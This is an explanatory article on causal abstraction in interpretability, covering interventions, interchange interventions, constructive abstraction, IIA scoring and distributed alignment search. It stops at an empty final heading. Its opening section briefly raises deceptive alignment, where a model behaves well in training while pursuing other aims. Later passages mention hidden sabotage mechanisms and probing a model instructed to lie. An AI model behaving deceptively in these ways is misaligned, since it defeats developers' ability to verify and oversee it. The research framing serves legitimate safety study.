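# Causal abstraction as a formal language for claims about neural network internals

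## What is being claimed when someone says a network computes something internally?

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple description accurately captures how a complicated system works. Researchers have applied it to weather patterns, human brains and artificial neural networks. For neural networks, the simple description is an algorithm of a few steps, and the complicated system is a trained network with up to billions of numerical parts. The theory specifies what must be true for the network to count as carrying out the algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose it as the foundation of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover algorithms from trained networks.

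Anyone who has a network's files can read every number in it and recompute every output, so in one sense people already know all the causal facts. But those facts come as an enormous list of multiplications and additions. Someone who says that a chatbot "works out the true answer and then decides whether to give it" is simplifying that list, and the simplification may be faithful or may only happen to fit the chatbot's behaviour. The difference matters for safety because a model can give good answers whether or not it has the aims its developers intended. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the usual behavioural safeguards, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful outputs), are not robust against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while having other aims.

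### Hidden states, directions and subspaces

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. In a feedforward network, numbers pass through the layers in one direction only. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The weights are set by a training procedure rather than by hand, and the procedure adjusts them little by little until the outputs come out right. The numbers that a layer's units produce on a given input are their activations, and the vector of these activations is the hidden state at that layer.

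Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a hand-built network small enough to follow on paper. It has four inputs, x1 to x4 (here always 0 or 1), two hidden layers of four units each and one output. The first hidden layer computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3).

On the input (1, 0, 1, 1) the hidden state at this layer is (1, 0, 0, 0), and on (0, 1, 1, 1) it is (0, 1, 0, 0). No single unit is enough to tell whether x1 and x2 are equal, since h1 is zero both when they are equal and when x2 is larger. The sum h1 + h2 is enough, since it is 0 when they are equal and 1 when they differ. A weighted sum like this measures how far the hidden state lies along a direction, here (1, 1, 0, 0). A subspace is everything one can reach by combining a few directions. The plane of h1 and h2 is a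 two-dimensional subspace of the four-dimensional space of hidden states, and it contains all of this layer's information about the first pair. The rest of the network compares the two pairs, and its output is positive exactly when one pair matches and the other does not.

In trained networks, however, a single unit typically helps represent several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions and subspaces more often than for individual units. A language model also has a separate hidden state at each layer for each position in the sequence of words or word fragments it processes. It computes the probabilities of the next word from only the final layer's hidden state at the last position (*Causal Tongue-Tie*, 2026, background section).

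### An algorithm as a causal model

The algorithm that the hand-built network is meant to carry out solves a task called hierarchical equality. Given two pairs of things, decide whether the pairs are alike in this respect: both match, or both fail to match. Psychologists have used versions of it to test for abstract thought; humans and chimpanzees succeed, and pigeons so far have not. There is an obvious way to do it, which Geiger, Harding and Icard write as a circuit with seven variables. A1 to A4 are the inputs, each 0 or 1. The others follow three rules:

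- B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and 0 otherwise.
- B2 is 1 if A3 equals A4, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 if B1 equals B2, and 0 otherwise.

This is a causal model, meaning a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from other variables. To run it, one sets the inputs and computes the other variables from them. On (1, 1, 0, 1), B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, so C is 0.

An intervention overrides the function that computes a variable, usually by fixing its value, and lets the rest run as before. If we fix B2 at 1 on the same input, C becomes 1 even though A3 and A4 still differ, because the intervention has cut their link to B2. Many philosophers of science also understand causes in terms of interventions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) sets out this interventionist view, on which one variable is a direct cause of another if some intervention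 on the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. By that standard, B2 is a cause of C, but not vice versa.

A neural network fits the same definition. Its variables are its activations, its functions are the weighted sums and ReLUs, and whoever runs it can overwrite any activation during the computation. The circuit and the network are therefore the same kind of object at different levels of detail, so we can compare the effects of interventions on each.

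### The same answers by another route

Behaviour, the most natural evidence about an algorithm, can fail to identify it even when every possible input is tested. The equality circuit has only sixteen possible input combinations, and C is 1 exactly when an even number of the four inputs are 1. A circuit that counts the ones and checks whether the total is even therefore gives the same sixteen answers without comparing any pair of inputs. So does a circuit that compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4.

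More varied tests would rule out some of these rival algorithms. Suppose the inputs are shapes instead of bits, and take triangle, square, triangle, pentagon. The original algorithm outputs yes, since neither pair matches, while the algorithm with the crossed pairs outputs no. But Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe a second circuit whose outputs match the equality circuit's on every input, so no such test can tell them apart. The second circuit has two inner variables. D1 is 1 if A1 equals A2. D2 is the answer to the whole task, computed from all four inputs in one step, and C copies D2. This circuit has no variable for whether A3 equals A4, and its D1 affects no other variable.

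A causal model of a network's behaviour has two variables, the input and the output, so a claim about anything in between goes beyond behaviour. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, prove this for a pair of small noisy networks. One is recurrent (its activations feed back into it at the next time step), and the other is a one-way chain. When the output is read at a fixed delay, the two networks have exactly the same output probabilities for every input, so no number of input-output trials could favour one over the other. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for one network over the other after about 17 trials.

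He and colleagues also measured the effect in trained networks. Thirty recurrent networks learned to report with 100 percent accuracy whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. They then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried this information, meaning that overwriting those units with their values from another input made the output follow the other input more than 90 percent of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. One could fairly object that the networks differ in where they store a variable and not in what algorithm they run, which raises the question of what "the same algorithm" means.

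Researchers have disagreed about what a network computes even when they could see every weight. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 59, that is, to add them and keep the remainder after division by 59. The networks placed the numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock face. According to Zhong and colleagues, some networks then added the two angles (the "clock" method), just as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Others averaged the two points and read the answer from the slice of the circle that contained the midpoint (the "pizza" method). The pizza method is weaker when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because the midpoint then lands close to the centre, where the slices meet. Its score for the correct answer therefore depends on how far apart the numbers are. The scores showed this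 dependence in one network with a simplified architecture. When the experimenters isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in that network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75 percent.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reanalyzed networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and reached the opposite conclusion. They grouped the units in the first layer after attention by the frequency each responds to, and examined each group as a whole. The supposed clock network showed the same flat disc of activations as the pizza network, and they hold that both run the same algorithm. The disagreement is hard to resolve partly because the earlier argument rested largely on output scores and gradients, and the later one on the shape of an internal layer. Without an agreed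 criterion for when a network runs a given algorithm, it is unclear which kind of evidence should decide the question.

### Present but not used

The other common kind of evidence comes from inside the network. A probe is a classifier, usually a very simple one, that researchers train to predict some property from a network's hidden states. If a probe can identify from the hidden state whether a sentence is in the past tense, or whether a statement is true, then the hidden state contains that information. Probing became popular in the study of language in the second half of the 2010s and produced a long catalogue of information found in networks' activations.

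In the second equality circuit, a probe on D1 would predict with perfect accuracy whether A1 equals A2. This doesn't show that the circuit compares the first pair on its way to the answer, because setting D1 to any value leaves C unchanged on all sixteen inputs. In the original circuit, flipping B1 flips C on every input. Both circuits contain the information, but only the original uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would say that the pond represents the word.

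Something similar happens in real models. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on trials where the model had answered incorrectly, a probe on the final layer picked out the correct answer 74 percent of the time, about 37 times the rate of guessing. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a network that solves Sudoku and maze puzzles. Probes could decode facts about the puzzle from the network's hidden states, but removing the directions the probes had found changed its behaviour about as little as removing random ones.

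Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to safety concerns in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They applied a truth probe to Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, while the model was under instructions to answer factual questions falsely. Using an auxiliary network, they split each hidden state into a sum of "features", each with its own direction. They ranked the features by how closely they line up with the probe, and again by how strongly small changes in them affect the model's answer. The two top-sixteen lists shared two features. Removing features that ranked high on both measures flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing as many random features flipped 1 percent.

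Some of that contrast is built in, since the shared features were required to be ones that the answer is sensitive to. It also narrowed, to about 12 versus 8.5 percent, when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. The result is that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which parts of a hidden state drive the output, even though the truth probe's direction as a whole does affect the answers.

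A probe's failure to find information also doesn't prove that the information is absent. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites work by Nadaf on 72 combinations of task and model. In five, a small share, certain vectors steered the model's output even though three decoding methods, including a two-layer probe, had failed to recover the answer.

Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt a stricter standard for when an internal part represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do the task, and it must be possible for the part to be wrong. B2 meets all three conditions. If A3 and A4 are both 1 and someone forces B2 to 0, B2 misrepresents the pair, and the answer at C is wrong as a result. D1 by itself fails the second condition.

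### From a claim to predictions

To find out whether a network uses some piece of information, one has to change that information inside the network and observe the effect. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a well-known early case, Othello-GPT, a language model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Probes could decode the state of the board from the model's activations. The experimenters then altered the activations until the probe decoded a board with one square changed, and the model's next moves shifted to ones that were legal on the altered board. This shift is much better evidence that the model uses the board state than the probe's success alone.

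Causal abstraction generalizes this. Someone who claims that a network runs the equality circuit has to name the parts of the network that play the roles of B1, B2, and so on. The claim then amounts to a set of predictions that changing those parts will change the network's output just as the matching intervention on the circuit changes C.

In the hand-built network, we can test the claim that h1 and h2 together play the role of B1. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the hidden state is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the output is above zero, which stands for "no". We then overwrite h1 and h2 with 1 and 0, their values on some input whose first pair differs. Using values from a run on another input makes this an interchange intervention, the standard test in the field. The circuit with B1 fixed at 0 gives C = 1, so the network should switch to "yes", and it does. The same claim about the second circuit, with D1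 in the role of B1, fails at the first attempt because C does not change. A more contrived choice of parts could rescue it, and philosophers of computation have long disputed how contrived a choice may be.

How useful this is for safety depends on two questions that the equality circuit is too simple to raise. One is whether the claims people care about can be expressed as variables and functions. "The model is honest" and "the model contains no hidden mechanism for sabotage" do not specify any, and the second claim is that something is absent, which no single intervention can show. The other question is whose concepts the variables represent. The person who wrote down B1 and B2 already thought in terms of pairs that match or do not, but a network that learned the task from examples may have divided it up in a way that nobody has a word for.

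## When exactly does a network count as implementing an algorithm?

In the hand-built network, overwriting h1 and h2 had the same effect on the answer as fixing B1 had in the circuit. A single match could be a coincidence, so the formal definition requires the network and the algorithm to match across a whole set of interventions. Most of the difficulty is in specifying which interventions belong to that set, and which intervention on the network corresponds to which on the algorithm.

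### Two interchange interventions by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard specify the hand-built network with three weight matrices, one for each step from layer to layer. With the signs of two entries in W3 corrected, the matrices are:

```
       1  -1   0   0           1  -1   1   0            1
W1 =  -1   1   0   0    W2 =   1  -1   1   0    W3 =    1
       0   0   1  -1          -1   1   0   1          -0.99
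       0   0  -1   1          -1   1   0   1          -0.99
```

Multiplying the row of inputs by W1 and applying ReLU yields the units h1 to h4, and the later steps work the same way. To follow them, write p for h1 + h2 and q for h3 + h4. On inputs of zeros and ones, p is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it differs, and q is the same for the second pair. W2 turns these into four units with the values ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. W3 combines the four into the output:

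y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

If both pairs match, y is 0. If exactly one pair differs, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If both differ, the ReLU's input is −1.98, so y is 0. An output of zero means "yes, the pairs are alike" and any positive output means "no", so the network is right on all sixteen inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard print the last two entries of W3 as +0.99, but the network solves the task only if they are negative. With +0.99, two differing pairs would give an output of 1.98, which means "no", where the circuit gives "yes". The minus signs appear in the output formula that Geiger and colleagues give for the larger network this one is based on.

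Call the network L, for low-level model, and the circuit H, for high-level model. For any causal model M, let Run(M) be the complete list of values that its variables take when it runs, and let M_i be the model after intervention i. Choosing an input also counts as an intervention, since it fixes the input variables, so Run(L_s) is the network's run on input s. An interchange intervention on a set of variables X, with source input s, is then

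X ← Proj_X(Run(M_s)),

where Proj_X picks the values of X out of the full list. In words, run the model on the source input, note the values of X, and run the model on the base input with X fixed at those values. One can also target several sets of variables at once, each with its own source input. Much of the literature on language models calls the same operation activation patching.

The base input is (1, 0, 1, 1) and the source input is (0, 0, 0, 1). In the base input, the values in the first pair differ and those in the second pair match. The source input has the opposite pattern. The first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0) on the base input and (0, 0, 0, 1) on the source input. The network outputs 0.01, or "no", for both.

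To test whether h1 and h2 play the role of B1, we copy their values from the source run into the base run. The hidden layer becomes (0, 0, 0, 0), so p and q are both 0, and the output falls to 0, or "yes". In the circuit, B1 is 1 on the source input. B2 is 1 on the base input, so fixing B1 at 1 there gives C = 1, which is also "yes".

To test whether h3 and h4 play the role of B2, we copy their values from the source input instead. The hidden layer becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), p and q are both 1, and the output is ReLU(−1.98) = 0, which again means "yes". In the circuit, B2 is 0 on the source input and B1 is 0 on the base input. They are equal, so C is 1, and the network and circuit agree again.

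### Exact transformation

The general condition behind these comparisons comes from research on causal models. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when two models with different amounts of detail can describe the same system. Their example of a failure is total blood cholesterol, which doctors once regarded as an important cause of heart disease. In some trials that changed it through diet, higher cholesterol led to more heart disease, and in others to less. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, and the current consensus is that LDL is harmful and HDL protective. "Raise total cholesterol" therefore covers two interventions with opposite effects. A model that contains only total cholesterol and heart disease can't predict whether a diet that raises total cholesterol will lead to more heart disease or less.

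To exclude such cases, Rubenstein and colleagues use two translations. The first, τ, turns each complete state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one. The second, ω, turns each allowed intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the simple one. In the version without probabilities, which suits neural networks, H is an exact transformation of L if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)) for every allowed intervention i.

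One can get from an intervention on the network to a state of the algorithm by running the network under the intervention and translating the result, or by translating the intervention and running the algorithm under it. The equation requires both routes to end in the same state. The original definition is for models with random inputs, so it compares probability distributions over states instead of single states.

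In the first worked example, the intervention i fixes the inputs at (1, 0, 1, 1) and both h1 and h2 at 0. Running the network gives thirteen numbers: the four inputs, eight zeros for the two hidden layers, and a zero for the output. These translate to A1 to A4 = (1, 0, 1, 1), B1 = 1, B2 = 1, and C = 1. The corresponding intervention on the circuit, ω(i), fixes the same inputs and sets B1 to 1, and running the circuit gives the same seven values. The equation requires all seven to match, so a network that reached the right answer with the wrong value for B2 would fail.

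The definition also places two conditions on ω. Every intervention on the simple model must have at least one counterpart in the detailed model. And ω must preserve order, meaning that if one intervention extends another by fixing more variables, its translation must also extend the other's translation. To see why, suppose that X1 is always 1, X2 is random, and the simple model contains only their sum. Fixing X2 at 0 makes the sum 1, so it translates to fixing the sum at 1. Fixing X1 at 0 as well translates to fixing the sum at 0. Each intervention has the right effect on its own, but the second extends the first only in the detailed model, because the simple model's sum can't be fixed at both 1 and 0.

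Whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm also depends on which interventions are allowed. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, in certain linear models, one can replace each of two large groups of variables with its average, provided that every intervention fixes a whole group at once. An intervention that fixed just one variable in a group would not correspond to any intervention on the average, because the average would still vary with the other variables.

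### Ruling out accidental matches

If few enough interventions are allowed, almost any model is an exact transformation of almost any other. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, show this with two arbitrary models, which could describe a thermostat and an election. Suppose each model's outside conditions have only one setting with nonzero probability, and nobody may intervene on either model. Let τ send every state of the thermostat model to the one state the election model ends up in. The equation then holds, and a similar τ makes it hold in the other direction, so each model is an exact transformation of the other although they have nothing in common. Beckers and Halpern block this by requiring a match for every probability distribution over the outside conditions.

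That repair does not rule out a second example. In the first model X1 causes X2, which copies its value, and in the second the two variables are unconnected. Suppose the only interventions allowed are fixing X1 in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second. Every allowed intervention leaves X1 and X2 equal, so each model again counts as a transformation of the other. The models match only because ω pairs "fix X1" with "fix both", even though τ leaves every state unchanged.

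Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ rather than choosing it freely. Setting X to x in the detailed model corresponds to setting Y to y in the simple model if τ maps the states with X = x onto exactly the states with Y = y. They also require τ to reach every state of the simple model. Otherwise the simple model could contain a switch that τ sets to on for every state of the detailed model, and could specify arbitrary effects of turning it off.

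I think this is the most important step in the definition's history for anyone applying it to neural networks. If the person proposing an algorithm could also choose freely which interventions count as matching, a failed test would prove little.

### Constructive abstraction

Two further requirements lead to the definition that interpretability researchers use. The first is that every intervention on the simple model must have a counterpart in the detailed one. Beckers and Halpern show how this can fail with a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, where the simple model records only the number of black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so if the whole upper half is black, the left half contains at least 2,500 black pixels. No intervention on the pixels can therefore set the first count to 5,000 and the second to 0.

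The second requirement is that the detailed variables fall into separate groups, one for each variable of the simple model, with any leftovers in a group of their own. This rules out, for example, a simple model whose variables are an object's kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh, when the detailed variables are mass m, velocity v and height h. Mass enters both formulas, so it would have to belong to both groups. Fixing the mass changes both energies without determining the value of either. The same problem arises with the shared units of trained networks, and researchers get around it by first using a learned alignment map to express the hidden state in new coordinates.

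When both requirements hold, the simple model is a constructive abstraction of the detailed one. Geiger and colleagues' definition assigns each variable X of the algorithm H a group Π_X of variables of the network L, with no overlap between groups, and a function π_X that translates the group's values into values of X. Translating every group gives τ, and translating interventions that fix whole groups gives ω. H is a constructive abstraction of L under this matching if it is an exact transformation of L under τ and ω.

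For the hand-built network, Geiger, Harding and Icard propose this matching:

| Circuit variable | Network variables | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | x1, x2, x3, x4 | same value |
| B1 | h1 and h2 | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| B2 | h3 and h4 | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| C | y | 1 if y is 0 or less, otherwise 0 |
| none | the four units of the second hidden layer | ignored |

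The following argument covers every interchange intervention. For any source input, the values copied into h1 and h2 are (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). So p is 0 when B1 is 1, and p is 1 when B1 is 0. The same is true of q and B2. The output depends only on p and q and is zero exactly when they are equal, which is exactly when B1 equals B2. This holds whether p and q come from the base input or from an intervention.

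For the larger network, which compares shapes, Geiger and colleagues check the cases by computer instead. Three shapes in four positions give 81 possible inputs. A base input can therefore be combined with one source input in 6,561 ways, or with two source inputs, one for each inner variable, in 531,441 ways. The network and the algorithm agree on every combination.

Geiger and colleagues also prove that any such matching amounts to a sequence of three operations. In the small network, the first operation drops the second hidden layer, so that y depends directly on h1 to h4. The second combines h1 and h2 into one variable whose values are pairs of numbers, and does the same for h3 and h4. The third treats the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) as a single value, "different". This discards information about which of two unequal inputs was larger, but the network's output never depends on that.

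### Values the network never reaches

The table's translation for B1 works only because interchange interventions never produce certain values, such as h1 = h2 = 1. No input gives this pair, since x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 can't both be positive. If someone sets both units to 1 anyway, the table translates this as B1 = 1, because the units are equal. But p is now 2, so if the second pair matches, the network outputs 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, or "no", while the circuit gives "yes".

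Changing the rule to "B1 is 1 if both units are zero" fixes that case, but no rule can fix them all. Suppose we set h1 to 200 and h2 to 0. If the second pair matches, the output is 200 − 198 = 2. If the second pair differs, the output is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01. The network outputs "no" both times. But in the circuit, changing B2 while B1 stays fixed always changes C, so the state (200, 0) can't stand for either value of B1.

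Definitions differ on whether a network can implement an algorithm when some values of its hidden units don't translate into values of the algorithm's variables. Beckers and Halpern require a translation for every value in a variable's range, so such a network would fail if its hidden units may take any real value. Geiger and colleagues allow translations that leave some values out. For tests with interchange interventions, they construct the translation by running the network on inputs. The values a group of units takes on an input are translated into the value the matching variable takes on that input. Values that no input produces have no translation, and the definition does not cover interventions that use them.

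The limit applies to each group separately, so the definition covers interventions that copy one group's values from one source input and another group's values from a second, even if no single input produces that combination. It also covers recursive interchange interventions, in which the copied values come from a run that itself contained an interchange intervention.

The claim that a network implements an algorithm therefore applies only to a stated set of inputs. An intervention that pushes a hidden state far outside its usual range can make the network stop matching the algorithm without refuting the claim. The claim also does not cover how the network behaves in hidden states that arise only on other inputs, which is a serious limitation when looking for a mechanism that rarely activates.

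### Scoring a wrong hypothesis

Constructive abstraction either holds or fails, and researchers who study trained networks usually want a measure of how nearly it holds. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which Geiger and colleagues credit to a 2022 paper, is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. In symbols,

IIA = E_i∼P [ 1{ Proj_out(τ(Run(L_i))) = Proj_out(Run(H_ω(i))) } ].

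P is the probability distribution from which the experimenter draws interventions, Proj_out picks out the output, the expression in braces is 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement, and E takes the average. Unlike the exact definition, the score compares only outputs. If the base input and the source input are always the same, the interventions change no values, and IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy at matching the algorithm.

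Under the matching in the table, the hand-built network scores 100 percent. Now suppose a researcher believes that h1 alone plays the role of B1. The idea is not absurd, since h1 does respond to some differences between x1 and x2. To test it, copy h1 from the source run, leave h2 as it is on the base input, and compare the output with that of the circuit after the matching change to B1. The second pair makes no difference to whether the outputs agree, so it is enough to go through the sixteen combinations of first pairs:

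| First pair in base input | Source (0, 0) | Source (1, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | agree | agree | agree | disagree |
| (1, 1) | agree | agree | agree | disagree |
| (1, 0) | agree | agree | agree | disagree |
| (0, 1) | disagree | disagree | agree | agree |

The wrong hypothesis passes 11 of 16 tests, an IIA of 68.75 percent. One of the failures has base input (0, 0, 0, 0) and source input (0, 1, 0, 0). The first pair differs in the source input, so B1 is 0 there, and copying it into the circuit's base run changes C from 1 to 0. In the network, h1 is 0 on both inputs because h2 is the unit that responds when x2 is the larger number. Copying h1 therefore leaves the output at "yes".

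The score of 68.75 percent overstates the match. In four of the sixteen tests, the base and source inputs are identical, so any network that solves the task is guaranteed to agree. Without those four, the score is 7 out of 12, or about 58 percent. For comparison, matching B1 to a unit that never changes would score 8 out of 16.

All five failures involve the pair (0, 1), in either the base input or the source input. An experimenter whose inputs never contained that pair would find agreement in all nine remaining tests. On those inputs, h2 is always 0, and h1 carries all the information about the first pair that the network uses. The hypothesis is therefore true of the network on one set of inputs and false on a larger one.

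We can also see that the hypothesis is wrong without running any intervention. Since h1 is 0 both when the pair matches and when x2 is larger, no function can translate that 0 into a value of B1, so the hypothesis fails the exact definition. IIA still yields a number because the experimenter takes the value of B1 from the source input instead of reading it off h1. Geiger and colleagues mention a stricter measure of imperfect matches, which Beckers and co-authors proposed in 2019. It uses the largest discrepancy across interventions instead of an average, so many successes can't make up for one bad failure.

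### From causal models to neural networks

Geiger and co-authors brought interchange interventions and causal abstraction together in the study of neural networks in papers from 2020 and 2021. A longer paper by Geiger and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, extends the theory to interventions that earlier versions could not express. An ordinary intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant, which discards the value the variable would have had. This is too crude when one number holds several pieces of information. They give the example of fixing one digit of a number. Setting the tens digit of 123 to 7 gives 173, and computing this requires the old value as well as the new digit.

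Geiger and colleagues allow such edits if they behave like ordinary interventions in two respects. Edits to different things must give the same result in either order, and a second edit to the same thing must override the first. Setting the digits of a number meets both conditions. For example, one can set the tens and the hundreds in either order. Allowing these edits lets a variable of the algorithm correspond to a direction in a hidden state instead of a set of whole units.

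Other researchers have rebuilt the theory using category theory, the mathematical study of structures and the maps between them. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022), a review of the definitions, traces this work back to 2020. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show that exact transformations, constructive abstractions and abstractions based on interchange interventions are all cases of one general condition. They also define a stricter relation, in which each individual function of the algorithm must correspond to a piece of the network. They see no consensus yet on which notion of abstraction suits which situation.

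Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a network implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network, possibly after the network's variables are re-expressed in new coordinates. They leave open whether this condition is also sufficient, partly because they have not yet restricted the choice of coordinates.

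## How are the matching parts of a real network found?

Geiger, Harding and Icard could say which units of the hand-built network match B1 because the weights were designed for that purpose. Nobody designs the weights of a trained network, so anyone who claims that it runs the equality circuit has to search for the matching parts. In early studies, researchers tried hand-picked groups of units and kept the group with the highest IIA. Trying every group soon becomes impossible as layers grow, because a layer with n units contains 2ⁿ possible groups. The approach also works only if some group of units matches the variable, and often none does.

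### Why single units seldom match

Training adjusts a network's weights according to its outputs, and many internal arrangements produce the same outputs. For example, in a layer with no ReLU, we can rotate the hidden states and apply the opposite rotation to the weights that read them without changing any output. A variable that occupied one unit is then spread over many, each of which also carries parts of other variables. The main hidden state of a language model, a running total to which every layer adds its results, can be rotated in much the same way. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to keep each variable in its own unit.

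*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to 1986 work in which Paul Smolensky and others described concepts as patterns across many units, with each unit taking part in many patterns.

Most current methods assume that each feature a network uses lies along a direction in the space of hidden states, or in a subspace spanned by a few directions. If this assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is true, some rotation of the hidden state gives the feature its own coordinates, and one can change it there without disturbing anything else. The hypothesis allows for features that need more than one direction. For example, language models place the months of the year around a circle, which lies in a two-dimensional subspace. But the hypothesis is an empirical claim, and it has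 exceptions. Csordás and co-authors reported in 2024 that some recurrent networks store the items of a sequence at different magnitudes instead of in different directions, and no rotation can separate those.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues built a search method on this assumption, distributed alignment search (DAS). It learns a rotation, which serves as the alignment map, by gradient descent, the same step-by-step adjustment that trains networks. The experimenter proposes an algorithm, picks a layer (and, in a language model, a word position), and decides how many of the rotated coordinates, k, to assign to the variable. Training then repeats these steps:

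1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the hidden state at the chosen layer for both.
2. Rotate both hidden states.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base state with those of the source state.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its run on the base input.
5. Run the algorithm on the base input with the matching variable fixed at its value on the source input, and compare the two outputs.
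6. Adjust the rotation slightly to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's.

The network's own weights never change. If U is the matrix whose columns are the k chosen directions, steps 2 to 4 replace the base state h_b with

h_new = h_b + U Uᵀ(h_s − h_b),

where h_s is the source state. In words, take the difference between the two states, keep only the part that lies in the chosen subspace, and add it to the base state. The rotation R is trained to minimize

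Loss(R) = Σ_b,s CE( L_R,s(b), H_s(b) ).

Here L_R,s(b) is the network's output on base input b after the swap with source s, and H_s(b) is the algorithm's output after the matching intervention. CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network assigns a low probability to the algorithm's answer.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1:

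h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

y = h1 + h2 − 1.8

A positive y means "true", and the network is right on all four inputs. The proposed algorithm copies x1 into a variable V1 and x2 into V2, then checks whether both are 1. If the base input is (0, 1) and V1 takes its value from the source input (1, 1), both variables are 1, so the algorithm outputs "true". The table shows what happens in the network when we rotate the hidden states back by different angles and then swap the first coordinate. To get a loss, I converted y into a probability with the standard logistic function.

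| Rotation | Base state | Source state | Base state after swap | y | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (−0.34, 0.94) | (0.60, 1.28) | (0.60, 0.94) | −0.26 (false) | 0.83 |
| 10° | (−0.17, 0.98) | (0.81, 1.16) | (0.81, 0.98) | −0.06 (false) | 0.72 |
| 20° | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.08 (true) | 0.65 |

The hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees, so rotating it back by 20 degrees recovers x1 and x2. Without any rotation, h1 looks like a good match for V1, since 15 of the 16 possible pairs of base and source inputs pass the test. At 10 degrees the score is still 15 out of 16, but the loss is lower. DAS trains on the loss instead of IIA because a count of successes doesn't change when the rotation changes slightly, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent can't use it to improve the rotation.

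The swap can be defined with any invertible function in place of the rotation, but a test that allows every such function proves much less.

### Equality and entailment

The first experiment with DAS used the hierarchical equality task. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on it, representing each object as a random vector, and the network solved the task perfectly even for objects that were not in the training data. They then searched the network for two variables: whether the first pair is equal and whether the second pair is equal. DAS found both in subspaces of the first layer, with an IIA of 100 percent. A search over blocks of neighbouring units reached at most 60 percent, and the units closest to the learned subspaces reached 73 percent, so a search over units would have missed the two variables.

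Geiger and colleagues also tested an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and makes all the comparisons in the last step. Its IIA was around 50 percent, which is chance. They could not find the first object's identity inside the subspace for the first comparison either. The subspace seems to record only whether the two objects in the pair are equal.

Their second experiment, on a language model called BERT, turned out differently. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word, as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". One variable of the proposed algorithm records whether the first word implies the second. DAS matched this variable to a subspace with an IIA of 100 percent. But a second rotation, within that subspace, split it into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 98 percent.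 So the model had stored the two words separately and had not yet compared them. The test for the relation succeeds anyway, because swapping both words also swaps whatever relation holds between them. The algorithm is still a correct abstraction of the model, since a translation can map pairs of words to "implies" or "does not imply". But the perfect score does not show that BERT had already computed the relation at that layer.

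A learned rotation might also create a match that the network's training did not put there. To check this, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights, which perform at chance. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They take this as evidence that DAS can't create new behaviour from random structure. That seems right for the small networks, but the results for the large ones show that a high IIA needs to be compared with a baseline.

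### Price ranges in Alpaca

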